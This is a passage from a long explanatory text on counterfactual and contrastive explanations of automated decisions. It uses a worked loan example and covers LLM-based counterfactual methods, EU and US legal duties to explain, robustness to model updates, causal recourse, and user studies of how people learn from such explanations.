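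Agents, which are programs that use a language model to take a series of actions, raise a further difficulty. Because the model picks its words partly at random, running it in a new situation shows what it tends to do there, but someone reviewing a particular episode may want to know what the agent would have done *given* what it actually did. Existing methods work out which random draws could have produced the observed words and replay those draws in the new situation. Replaying them always makes the same words more likely, even when their meaning has changed.

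*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a text game. An agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which means hiding. To predict what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, a method that works on the words keeps the choice of option 2. But in the lion scene option 2 means facing the animal, so the method predicts more bravery from an agent that has just been cautious.

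Their method instead uses the action's meaning. It labels hiding as "cautious", estimates how likely the agent is to act cautiously in the lion scene given that observation, and divides that probability among the cautious options. Suppose the agent would normally face the lion 40% of the time and choose each of two cautious options 30% of the time. If having hidden from the bear raises the chance of caution from 60% to 90%, each cautious option rises to 45% and facing the lion falls to 10%.

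Pona and colleagues tested this on short biographies by altering a model so that it wrote about women instead of men. The most likely profession should have stayed the same, but it changed in 40% of cases with the word-based method and in 4% with their method. In a test on emotions in online comments, the figures for the same model were 32% and 2%. When another language model invented the categories, the gap narrowed, with figures of 54% and 27%. The tests used small, old models, and they favor the method because they measure whether it preserves what it was designed to preserve. They can't show what the agent would have done, because nobody can rerun the same episode with the counterfactual change.

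The method also takes many samples, and someone has to choose the categories. A lender could use "approved", "offered less", "asked for documents" and "refused". If it left out "asked for documents", it would have to count those cases under another category and could misreport why the agent had not approved a loan.

### Rerunning the model and searching from outside

Before showing an applicant a counterfactual from the deciding model, the lender should always rerun the model on it, and must use the same model version, instructions and settings as in the original decision. The lender should do this more than once, because a language model's outputs can vary from run to run (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). Repeated runs matter most for small edits, because in Mayne and colleagues' check the model's decisions were least consistent right beside its threshold, where the nearest counterfactual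 lies. A figure slightly past the threshold is safer to recommend.

The lender should also rerun the unedited application. If the model refuses it 20 times out of 20 and approves the edited version 20 times out of 20, the lender can tell the applicant plainly which change would have led to approval. If the model refuses the original only 12 times out of 20, the refusal was partly random, and a counterfactual would wrongly attribute it to the applicant's figures. The lender should pass that application to a member of staff.

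Searching from outside the model avoids relying on its self-knowledge. A program puts different numbers into the same sentence, runs the model on each version and keeps the one closest to the original that changes the decision. For text without numbers, Karvonen and colleagues had another language model propose 5 to 15 experiments per case and run each one, at a cost of about $1 to $2. When an AI agent instead used any of three tools for reading the deciding model's internal activity, it predicted the edits' effects no better than it did from the conversation alone.

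The two approaches also work well together. The plain request usually gives a valid counterfactual that changes too much, so a program can trim it. Starting from an income of £90,000, no debt and five years in the job, the program restores the income to £40,000 and then the debt to £20,000, and the model approves both times. The program then shortens the time in the job until the model refuses. The shortest time approved is two years, found after five successful runs. Restoring the time in the job first would have led to an income of £60,000 instead, so the program should try several orders and offer more than one answer.

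A counterfactual search that changes only the figures in a loan application will miss the effects of wording. The model might refuse an applicant who writes "I only started last year" and approve one who writes "I have been there for one year", although the two mean the same. The lender should test such rewordings itself, along with changes of name, sex and age. Advice to phrase things better is no use to an applicant, and a model whose decisions depend on such differences in phrasing should not be deciding loans.

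## What the answer commits the operator to

An applicant who reads "With two years in the job you would have been approved" can safely conclude that, on the day of the decision, the model would have approved the same application with that one figure changed. Many will also conclude that they will get the loan if they stay another year, but by then the lender may use a different model and their income and debt may have changed.

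The lender chooses how much to promise, but the law sets a minimum for what it must explain.

### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

If the lender has customers in the European Union (EU), Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives them the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still decide this way if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the applicant have a member of staff intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. The UK has its own version of these rules.

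Article 15 lets the applicant ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on that phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

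The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, clear enough for her to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Austrian court could, however, find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. That comes close to endorsing counterfactuals, but the CJEU offered it as one possibility and left the decision to the Austrian court.

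A single counterfactual probably isn't enough. In its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court wrote that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and how. The counterfactual "two years in the job" doesn't show that the model also used income and debt. Article 15 separately entitles applicants to see their data, which they need to spot a clerk's typing error. A reply that lists the three figures, their points and a change to each comes much closer to meeting that standard. The changes must also come from the model that made the decision, because changes from an imitation of that model may not describe what the lender "actually applied".

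An operator doesn't necessarily avoid these duties by using someone else's score. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the court ruled in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. The agency that calculated the score may then have to explain it.

The EU is revising the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026, and White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations on the final text would follow. The campaign network EDRi noted in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft of the Council's first compromise had dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22. The final text could still differ.

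### Article 86 of the AI Act

At many lenders, a loan officer sees the model's output and then decides. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers such decisions when the output comes from a "high-risk" system, and these include systems that judge people's creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. The article applies only where no other EU law gives the same right, so the GDPR comes first for a fully automated refusal.

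On its face, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments kept that date. Those amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter.

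Two other provisions may leave Article 86 with little effect until then. The postponed rules include the one that classifies systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system is high-risk yet. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the high-risk chapter starts to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A private lender could therefore argue that Article 86 won't cover its current model for years. A court might disagree, but a lender that explains its decisions anyway avoids that risk.

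A counterfactual alone wouldn't satisfy Article 86, because it doesn't describe the loan officer's part in the decision. If the officer can overrule the model, the lender can't tell the applicant "you would have been approved", because it knows only that the model would have recommended approval.

The consumer federation BEUC goes further in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), which argues that an explanation must let people recognise possible breaches of the Act, such as missing human oversight, so that they can complain. It also recommends that companies explain significant decisions without being asked, and give reasons when they refuse to explain. These are a campaign group's proposals for official guidelines, but the link between explanations and complaints follows the court's reasoning on the GDPR.

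### US notices for refused credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. "You scored 6 and needed 10" would therefore need more detail.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes a method for choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system, though it doesn't require any particular method. The lender compares the applicant's points for each feature with the average among people who only just passed, and reports the features where the applicant fell furthest below that average. The averages below are invented.

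| Feature | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Debt | −6 | −3 | 3 |
| Years in current job | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The notice would give debt first and income second. It would leave out time in the job, even though the nearest counterfactual was a second year there. A US lender therefore needs to send the principal reasons as well as any counterfactual. It should also check the current commentary, since regulators can revise it.

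Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out a weakness in both kinds of explanation. Each highlights a few features and withholds the rest, and the lender has considerable freedom in choosing which to highlight.

### When the model changes

Suppose the lender retrains its model on last year's borrowers, and a year in the job is now worth 3.5 points instead of 4. The applicant returns with two years in the job and the same income and debt, and scores 8 − 6 + 7 = 9, which is below the threshold. The other two changes would also have failed. With one year in the job, a debt of £6,600 now scores 9.52 and an income of £60,000 scores 9.5. Because the nearest counterfactuals lie right at the threshold, a small shift in the model can make them fail.

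Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) found in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* that updating a model could invalidate counterfactuals from leading methods, whether the update reflected changes over time, differences between places or corrections to the data. They also proved that there is a trade-off between how small a change a counterfactual requires of someone and how likely it is to remain valid after an update.

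Neural networks can be even less stable. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) retrained networks after changing only the random starting weights or removing a single training example. The new networks often gave a different decision on counterfactuals generated for the original networks.

A lender can measure its own failure rate by running last year's counterfactuals through this year's model and counting how many no longer lead to approval. It can't rely on the rates from these experiments, because the failure rate depends on how much its own model changes.

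Some methods allow in advance for changes to the model. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) describes a search for a counterfactual that works even on the worst model within a set range of the current one. Suppose each number in the loan formula could move by up to 0.25. The worst case for this applicant gives 1.75 points for income, −3.25 for debt and 3.75 for each year in the job. Two years in the job would then score only 8, so the applicant would need two years and seven months, which scores 10.19. That answer would also have remained valid after the retraining described above, but it is seven months longer than the current model requires.

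A bigger margin isn't a dependable fix for neural networks. Black and colleagues found that the counterfactuals that lasted were in regions where the model's output changed slowly, so they search for counterfactuals there instead.

The lender could also take on the risk itself. For a year after a refusal, it could run the applicant's new figures through both the old model and the new one, and approve the loan if either model does. It would sometimes lend to people the new model rates as too risky, but applicants could rely on the answer they were given for at least a year.

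### When one action changes several figures

Suppose the applicant follows the advice about income by taking a new job that pays £60,000. Their time in the current job drops to zero, and the score is 12 − 6 + 0 = 6, the same as before. The counterfactual was valid, but it described an application with a higher income and an unchanged job history, which the applicant could not achieve by changing jobs.

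Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that advice should recommend actions rather than altered cases. Their method needs a causal model, a set of equations describing how each feature depends on the others. The program applies an action to one feature, works out the effect on the features that depend on it, and then runs the decision model on the result.

This can also make the advice less demanding. Suppose every extra £10,000 of pay in the present job lets the applicant clear £5,000 of debt. A rise to £51,500 would reduce the debt to £14,250, for a score of 10.3 − 4.275 + 4 = 10.025. The ordinary counterfactual required £60,000 because it held the debt constant.

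The lender rarely knows these equations. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in a follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Recourse under Imperfect Causal Knowledge* (2020), that nobody can guarantee an action will work without knowing the true equations. They propose choosing actions that are likely to succeed given partial knowledge, such as which features affect which others. A lender's guess that higher earners pay off debt may hold on average but fail for an applicant who supports a parent.

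Barocas and colleagues object more broadly that a change in a feature may not correspond to any clear action, and that the spread of values in past data doesn't show how hard a change is for a particular person. A change can also affect parts of life that the model ignores, as when an applicant takes a second job and has less time for their children. They add that advice that respects people's choices seems to require the lender to know a great deal about their lives, which is itself an intrusion.

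The intrusion is the easiest of these to reduce, by letting applicants reject a suggestion without giving a reason. For the rest, it helps to distinguish using a counterfactual as a description from using it as advice. "Two years in the job would have been enough" can be a true description of how the model treated an application regardless of cause and effect outside the model, and it can help someone contest the decision. All of these objections apply when it is used as advice. Sokol and Flach recommend telling users explicitly that such explanations may suggest actions but are not causal.

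### Thresholds, copying and gaming

Exact answers disclose parts of the model. Sokol and Flach note that a Glass-Box reply such as "had you been older than 25" reveals a test in the decision tree, so someone who asks enough questions can rebuild the tree. In *Model Extraction from Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs trained close copies of models from the counterfactuals those models produced, even with few queries.

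One letter would reveal the whole loan formula to anyone who guesses that the model is a simple sum. The applicant learns that £20,000 more income, about £13,333 less debt or one more year in the job would each make up the same 4 points. Dividing 4 by each change gives 2 points for every £10,000 of income, 3 for every £10,000 less debt and 4 for every year in the job.

Sokol and Flach suggest limiting the number of queries from users the operator doesn't trust, adding random noise to the figures, or using phrases such as "slightly older". These measures burden honest users to different degrees. Noise, like careless rounding, can make the reply false. "A lower debt" is true but useless to someone who has to clear £13,400. It also leaves out the extent of the change, which the CJEU's example covers. Rounding to the safe side, say to £6,000, keeps the reply true but hides very little.

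Query limits do the least harm if they target bulk use. Applicants should be able to ask as many questions as they like about their own applications, but limits should apply to an account that submits hundreds of different people's details. These limits can slow down someone copying a large model, but they won't protect a formula with three features.

A lender in the EU can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling the model a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company which believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also held that national laws can't refuse access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

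Applicants may also game the system, and secrecy is a poor defence against this. An applicant who pays off £13,400 becomes safer to lend to, but one who does so with an undisclosed loan from a relative improves only the score. The lender can catch some of this by checking the figures, and can avoid features that are easy to fake. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) go further and propose that systems recommend only actions that would improve the real outcome, here the chance of repayment. That again requires knowing what causes what.

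### The caveats a reply should carry

This reply is for a fully automated decision by the lender's own model:

> "On 3 December our model refused your loan application. It used your income (£40,000), your debt (£20,000) and your time in your current job (1 year). You scored 6 points and needed 10. If any of these figures is wrong, you can tell us and we will decide again. On that day, 2 years in the job, a debt of £6,600 or an income of £60,000 would each have been enough, with the other two figures unchanged. We can't promise the same for a future application, because our model and your other figures may change. For example, a new job would restart your time in the job. Before you make a big change to get this loan, you can ask us to check the figures you expect to have. You can also ask a member of staff to review the decision, and tell them anything the model didn't take into account."

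The offer to check expected figures helps the applicant more than the warning before it does. Someone considering the £60,000 job can find out before resigning that they would still score 6. The program should run those figures through the model in use at the time, and the lender should give the date of any planned update it knows about.

If the lender decides to honour its counterfactuals for a year, it should replace "This is not a promise" with the terms and the end date. If a loan officer made the decision, the reply should explain what the officer considered, and "would have been enough" should become "would have led the model to recommend approval". A US lender should add the principal reasons. In a voice conversation, the whole text would take more than a minute to read out, so most of it can go in a written copy. The spoken reply still has to include "that day, with the other two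 figures unchanged" in the same sentence as the counterfactual.

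## What people learn from contrastive and counterfactual answers

An applicant can receive a valid, carefully rounded reply with the right caveats and still come away with a wrong idea of how the lender decides. Only tests with people can show how often that happens, and most inventors of explanation methods don't run any. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21% included a test with users, and about 7% tested a particular property of the method.

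### How researchers measure understanding

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to show it to people and have them rate how satisfied they are or how well they think they understand the system. Lenders have reason to care about these ratings, since dissatisfied applicants complain. But people tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated mechanisms, so the ratings can rise without people learning more.

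Simulation tasks test what people know about a model by having them study some of its decisions, then predict its decisions on new cases. An applicant who understands the loan formula, for example, should be able to say whether a neighbour would get the loan. Researchers can also ask participants for a change that would reverse a decision. Warren and colleagues report that people in earlier studies did worse on this version, so two studies of the same explanation can reach different results if one uses a harder task.

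Explanations may also help people notice when a model is wrong. For example, an applicant might notice that the lender has the wrong job history, or a loan officer might notice that the model didn't take a guarantor into account. To measure this, researchers include some wrong decisions in their studies and count how often people reject them. People who accept them are over-relying on the model.

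Finally, researchers can measure the quality of people's own decisions, either with the model's help or after it is removed. This is different from measuring how well they understand the model. A loan officer who copies a good model can make good decisions without understanding it, and someone who predicts a bad model's outputs perfectly may still make poor decisions.

### A second applicant

Suppose the loan applicant reads "With 2 years in your current job, you would have been approved" and can repeat it correctly. They then hear about a second applicant, who earns £30,000, owes £30,000 and has spent 3 years in the job. The first applicant will probably predict approval, because 3 years is more than 2. But the second applicant's score is 6 − 9 + 12 = 9, so the lender refuses.

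The counterfactual was true only for the first applicant's income and debt. The second applicant would need 3 years and 3 months, so someone who reads "2 years" as a rule for everybody has misunderstood the model, even though they understood the explanation.

How badly that person does on a simulation task depends on the cases the researcher picks.

| Case | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Lender's decision | Prediction from "2 years is enough" |
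|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £40,000 | £20,000 | 3 | 14 | Approved | Approved |
| B | £30,000 | £20,000 | 1 | 4 | Refused | Refused |
| C (the second applicant) | £30,000 | £30,000 | 3 | 9 | Refused | Approved |
| D | £70,000 | £20,000 | 1 | 12 | Approved | Refused |

The false rule is always right on cases A and B and always wrong on C and D. A test made up mostly of cases like A and B would therefore overrate the explanation. A good test includes many cases in which the feature named in the explanation favors one decision but the other features outweigh it.

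More counterfactuals would help in principle. With all three single changes, the applicant could work out that a year in the job is worth the same as £20,000 more income or about £13,333 less debt. The second applicant has two more years in the job than the first, but £10,000 less income offsets half a year of that, and £10,000 more debt offsets three quarters of a year. The net gain is three quarters of a year, and the first applicant needed a whole year. This reasoning gives the right answer, but few people would attempt it, and it works only because the model adds up its features. A table of points for each feature gives the same answer with much less effort.

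### Counterfactuals against plain reasons

In an early comparison, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) used an invented system with inputs called A, B and C, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw examples with explanations and then took a test. Later researchers disagree about the results. According to Warren and colleagues, answers to "why", "why not", "how to" and "what if" all improved performance compared with no explanation, and "what if" did no better than the others. But Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, write that people who received "what if" explanations did no better than people who received none. Neither account reports an advantage for counterfactual-style explanations over plain reasons.

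Warren and colleagues made the comparison directly, with 127 people and an imaginary app that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit to drive. The app uses five features: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the stomach is full or empty. Participants first judged 40 drinkers, seeing the app's decision after each answer, and then judged 40 new ones with no feedback.

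The three groups differed only in the sentence that came with the app's decision. One group read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another read causal statements, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". The control group read only that John was over the limit.

| Average result | Counterfactual | Causal | Decision only |
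|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (sum of ratings) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (sum of ratings) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

People who read counterfactuals predicted more accurately than the control group. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, at fewer than four extra correct answers out of 80. The causal group scored between the other two and did not differ reliably from either. All three groups did only modestly better than guessing, partly because the researchers had picked cases in which one small change would reverse the decision.

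The ratings followed a different pattern. Participants were clearly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal statements, and trusted the app more, but they didn't rate counterfactuals reliably higher than no explanation. The causal statements may have annoyed people by repeating a figure already on the screen. A counterfactual adds a value on the other side of the limit, so the study can't separate the effect of the "if" wording from the effect of the extra figure. A lender that writes "because you have spent only 1 year in your job" also repeats a figure the applicant already knows, and can fix this by adding the figure that would have been enough.

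The doctoral thesis *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024) reports two further experiments, with 136 and 211 people. It concludes from all three experiments that counterfactuals improve understanding slightly more than causal explanations do, and that people prefer counterfactuals.

### Features with two values and features with many

In the drink-driving study, the kind of feature made more difference than the kind of explanation. Participants predicted better when asked to consider a categorical feature (gender or stomach fullness), which takes one of a few fixed values, than a continuous one (units, weight or time), which varies along a scale. They also improved on the categorical features between the two halves of the study, but not on the continuous ones.

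Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of values a feature has matters more than its type. The cases included 60 drinking times and 36 weights, but only two values each for gender and stomach fullness. People see a full stomach often enough that they can soon learn its effect, but they may never see the same weight twice.

All three loan features are continuous, so applicants may find counterfactuals about them hard to learn from. It would be better for the lender to keep the figures and show how many points each is worth than to describe time in the job as "short" or "long". The formula has no such categories, and the second applicant's 3 years would be "long" but still not enough. If a model does use a category, such as whether someone rents or owns a home, a counterfactual about that feature may be a good one to show first.

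### Rules against examples

A contrastive answer can state a rule or show an example. For the loan applicant, a rule might be "with this income and debt, we approve people who have spent at least 2 years in the job". An example might be the past applicant with an income of £45,000, a debt of £15,000 and 2 years in the job who got the loan. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of answer in a simulated app that gave advice about insulin doses.

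According to Warren and colleagues' summary of the results, people who saw rules had a stronger sense that they understood the system than the control group did. They were also better at identifying the feature that had decided a case than either the control group or people who saw examples. But neither rules nor examples helped people predict the system's advice, and people tended to follow that advice when it was wrong.

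The experiment reproduced the second applicant's problem. Participants could say what had decided the case in front of them but could not apply that knowledge to the next one. Ratings can also mislead here, because a survey alone would have made the rules look successful.

### Closest against plausible counterfactuals

Designers often want counterfactuals to resemble real cases, even if this means a larger change. Kuhl and colleagues tested whether people learn more from such counterfactuals, using a game about feeding aliens. In each of 12 rounds, players chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model calculated how much the pack of aliens grew or shrank. After every second round, the game showed players choices that would have given better results. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, while the other saw plausible ones taken from the model's training data.

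Players who saw the closest counterfactuals ended up with larger packs than players who saw plausible ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The gap was clear in the last two rounds. Both groups found the feedback equally useful and easy to understand, so a survey would not have shown the difference.

Under the model's hidden rule, one plant made the pack grow only if the player also chose one or two leaves of a second plant or at least four of a third. When the researchers asked which plants mattered, players in the closest group correctly judged an average of 2.9 of the 5 plants, and those in the plausible group 3.2. Guessing would give 2.5. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, so the group that did better in the game showed no clear advantage in identifying which plants mattered.

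That makes sense if they did well by copying or adjusting the game's suggestions. The game measured how well people use counterfactuals, which is the skill an applicant who plans to reapply needs. It provides weaker evidence of how well people would predict another applicant's result.

The study began with 100 people, and the researchers removed 26 for careless answers or suspiciously fast play. The plausible group lost 16 people, leaving 34, and the closest group lost 10, leaving 40. Uneven losses can distort a comparison. Kuhl and colleagues also point out that nobody knows what a plausible alien diet looks like. Loan applicants may react differently to an odd suggestion because they know what a plausible salary looks like.

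### Answers aimed at a likely mistake

Loan officers also read explanations, and a lender may want them to get better at judging applications themselves. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested whether contrastive explanations teach people to decide well without help. The 628 participants had to pick the best of seven forms of exercise for fictional people such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the better answer is Pilates.

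An ordinary explanation, which the researchers call "unilateral", lists everything in favour of Pilates: its intensity suits Natalie, it builds muscle and flexibility, and she can do it indoors with a group. The contrastive explanation names resistance training as the popular choice and explains only where Pilates beats it, which is flexibility. The program produces this explanation in four steps:

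1. A model based on an exercise scientist's rankings recommends an exercise, which is the fact. The researchers made it recommend a wrong one in some tasks.
2. A second model, trained on the choices of ordinary people, predicts the most popular alternative. This is the foil.
3. The program scores both exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, using the scientist's weights, and subtracts one set of scores from the other. Only the aspects with a difference go into the explanation.
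4. GPT-4 turns those aspects into sentences and adds background facts, such as that running is good for the heart.

Participants did five tasks without help, then a block in which all but one group had the AI's suggestions, then five more without help. The suggestions were right 71.4% of the time, while unaided people pick the best exercise about 30% of the time. The groups with AI saw a unilateral explanation, a contrast with the predicted foil, a contrast with a random foil, or a contrast with the choice they had already made.

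People who saw contrasts with the predicted foil improved more than people who saw unilateral explanations, and they made equally good decisions while they had help. Asking people for their own choice first gave no extra benefit and left them feeling less competent and less in control. An interface designer can therefore save users a step by predicting the foil. For example, a lender that offers two loan sizes could record which one refused applicants say they hoped for, and use the most common answer as the default foil.

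The study doesn't prove that the contrast itself caused the improvement. To write the contrastive explanations, GPT-4 received the exact respects in which the scientist's model rated one exercise above the other. For the unilateral ones, it received only the recommended exercise and a general list of what to consider. Participants may therefore have learned more about the scientist's priorities from the contrastive texts. The random-foil group got the same kind of extra information and did only marginally worse than the predicted-foil group, which fits this reading. Buçinca and colleagues also measured learning only over a single session.

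### What people say they prefer

The remaining studies collected ratings and choices, so they show what people like and not what they learn.

Two experiments by Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*, support contrastive answers. One tested explanations that start from what a reader might expect. For example, a model gives a priority nursery place to a child who already has good childcare, although such children usually go on the waiting list. The explanation gives the usual outcome first, then adds that among children of average health whose parents have demanding jobs, those with good childcare almost always get priority. Participants rated such explanations at least as good as ones that only listed the model's steps, and valued them most when they had expected a different outcome.

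In the other experiment, people imagined receiving a prediction about their risk of heart disease. The researchers asked them to try to understand, change or keep the prediction, and let them choose follow-up questions. Whatever the goal, the most popular question was which changes would lead to a specific different prediction. People found the answers especially useful for changing the outcome. Liao and colleagues' informants had rarely heard this question, but the participants here chose from a short list and were responding to an imaginary prediction.

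Contrastive explanations did less well in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Lay people read scenarios about decisions such as medical diagnoses and loans, and rated six kinds of explanation. Some compared the person with a hypothetical version of themselves, with their own past or with somebody who got the opposite result. Others described people with the same result or listed every cause. Contrastive explanations were neither the most preferred nor the easiest to understand overall. Ratings varied with the situation, the person's characteristics and the mental effort the explanation took. Ahn and colleagues wanted to make sense of inconsistent earlier findings. For example, contrastive explanations had improved decisions about emotions in speech, but elsewhere had failed to give people an appropriate level of trust.

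*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies programs that choose actions using stored beliefs, goals and preferences. In its example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the office kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you do that?" contains six items, including the fact that a colleague with a coffee machine is out. The answer to "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" contains two: the agent had its own card, and it ranks that option higher. In computer-generated examples, full explanations grew longer as the agent's plans became more complex, while contrastive ones stayed about the same length.

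Winikoff then showed people three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. People given contrastive explanations trusted both machines more than people given full ones. In two scenarios, people given a full explanation were less confident than people given none that the machine had done the right thing. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can lower confidence.

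One of the scenarios also shows the effect of a badly chosen foil. The contrastive explanation covered why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. That didn't help anyone wondering why the robot flipped it at that moment. People preferred the full explanation in this scenario. A lender would make the same mistake by replying about the smaller loan to someone who applied for the full one.

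Lower confidence is sometimes the right result. The machines in Winikoff's study had acted sensibly, so doubting them was a mistake, but an applicant should trust a lender's model less if a full list of points shows that it penalises something absurd.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from treating ratings as measures of learning. In van der Waa and colleagues' study, people felt they understood more, but their predictions were no better. In Kuhl and colleagues' game, performance differed but ratings did not. Ratings can miss a real benefit or suggest one that doesn't exist. The preference studies don't conflict with the simulation studies, because the two measure different things.

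Differences in the task explain some of the rest. Kuhl and colleagues think that their players learned more than Lim and colleagues' participants because the players had a goal and received feedback on their choices. That is plausible, but players could also use the latest suggestion in the next round, whereas people taking a test must rely on memory. Some of the apparent advantage of interactive tasks may come from still having the answer in view.

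The type of feature strongly affects scores but doesn't explain much of the disagreement. In the drink-driving study, explanations helped about equally whichever feature people were considering. A study that uses mostly continuous features should therefore find lower scores in every group, but not necessarily a smaller benefit from explanations.

Prior knowledge probably matters more. Most adults would guess that lenders prefer applicants with high incomes and little debt, so they could predict many loan decisions without an explanation. The same knowledge misleads people when a model contradicts common sense. For example, the lender's model might add points for debt because past borrowers with large debts had already passed other lenders' checks. People would keep predicting refusal for applicants in debt until an explanation made the reversal obvious. Testing people on an invented system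 avoids these effects, but it also removes the knowledge that real applicants would use.

Many studies are also too small to reliably detect the effects they test for. In the drink-driving study, the gap between the counterfactual and causal groups was about a quarter of the typical spread between participants. By a standard calculation, a study would need roughly 235 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, and this one had about 42. It found no reliable difference between the groups, but that doesn't show that the two kinds of explanation work equally well.

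Small studies with many comparisons can also produce false positives. Winikoff had about 35 people per group and asked the same questions about six scenarios. Contrastive explanations scored higher than full ones on people's sense of understanding in one of the six. If the two kinds of explanation were equal on this measure, six such tests would still produce at least one "significant" result about a quarter of the time. The finding on trust is firmer because it appeared for both machines.

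### Stretching one answer too far

Sokol and Flach noticed visitors applying one Glass-Box explanation to other, similar applicants, as the first loan applicant does with the second. People can also overextend a counterfactual by applying what it shows about the model to the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this in two experiments with 93 and 271 people.

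Participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, from having an advanced degree to owning an office plant or renting a penthouse. Some knew nothing more. Others learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The rest also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated how strongly they would recommend each step to Tom.

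People who read the counterfactuals recommended the steps more strongly, even though buying a plant is very unlikely to lead to a raise. They didn't rate the factors as better predictors of salary than people who saw only the AI's prediction did, so the counterfactuals had changed their beliefs about what causes higher pay. The effect was small, and it was absent for the advanced degree and for working in the private or public sector, which people already thought worth acting on.

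One weakness of the design is that the counterfactuals also revealed which way each factor worked. People who saw only the prediction knew that the system used office plants but not that owning one counted in Tom's favour. Some of the stronger recommendations may reflect that extra information.

In the second experiment, half the participants also read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations described those correlations, not the causes of higher salaries. With the note, people who read counterfactuals gave recommendations no stronger than those of people who had seen only the prediction. A lender could add a similar note: "This describes how our model scored your application. It doesn't mean that a longer time in a job makes someone a better borrower."

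Tešić and Hahn did not test whether that sentence stops people from applying the answer to someone else, and it might not. To prevent that, the lender could add, "Someone with a lower income or more debt might need longer than 2 years." It can check whether this works by showing some people the reply with the sentence and others the reply without it, then asking both groups whether the second applicant would get the loan. If most people who saw the sentence still predict approval, the lender should put the points for each feature next to the counterfactual and run the test again.

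## What a conversation adds to understanding and reliance

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers varied the explanation but not the interface. Others have kept the explanations much the same and varied whether people get them by chatting, clicking through a dashboard or reading a page. These studies measure three different abilities. A loan officer using the lender's model may need to look up what an applicant would score with a debt of £10,000, predict how the model will treat the second applicant, or notice that it refused someone only because a clerk mistyped their time in the job.

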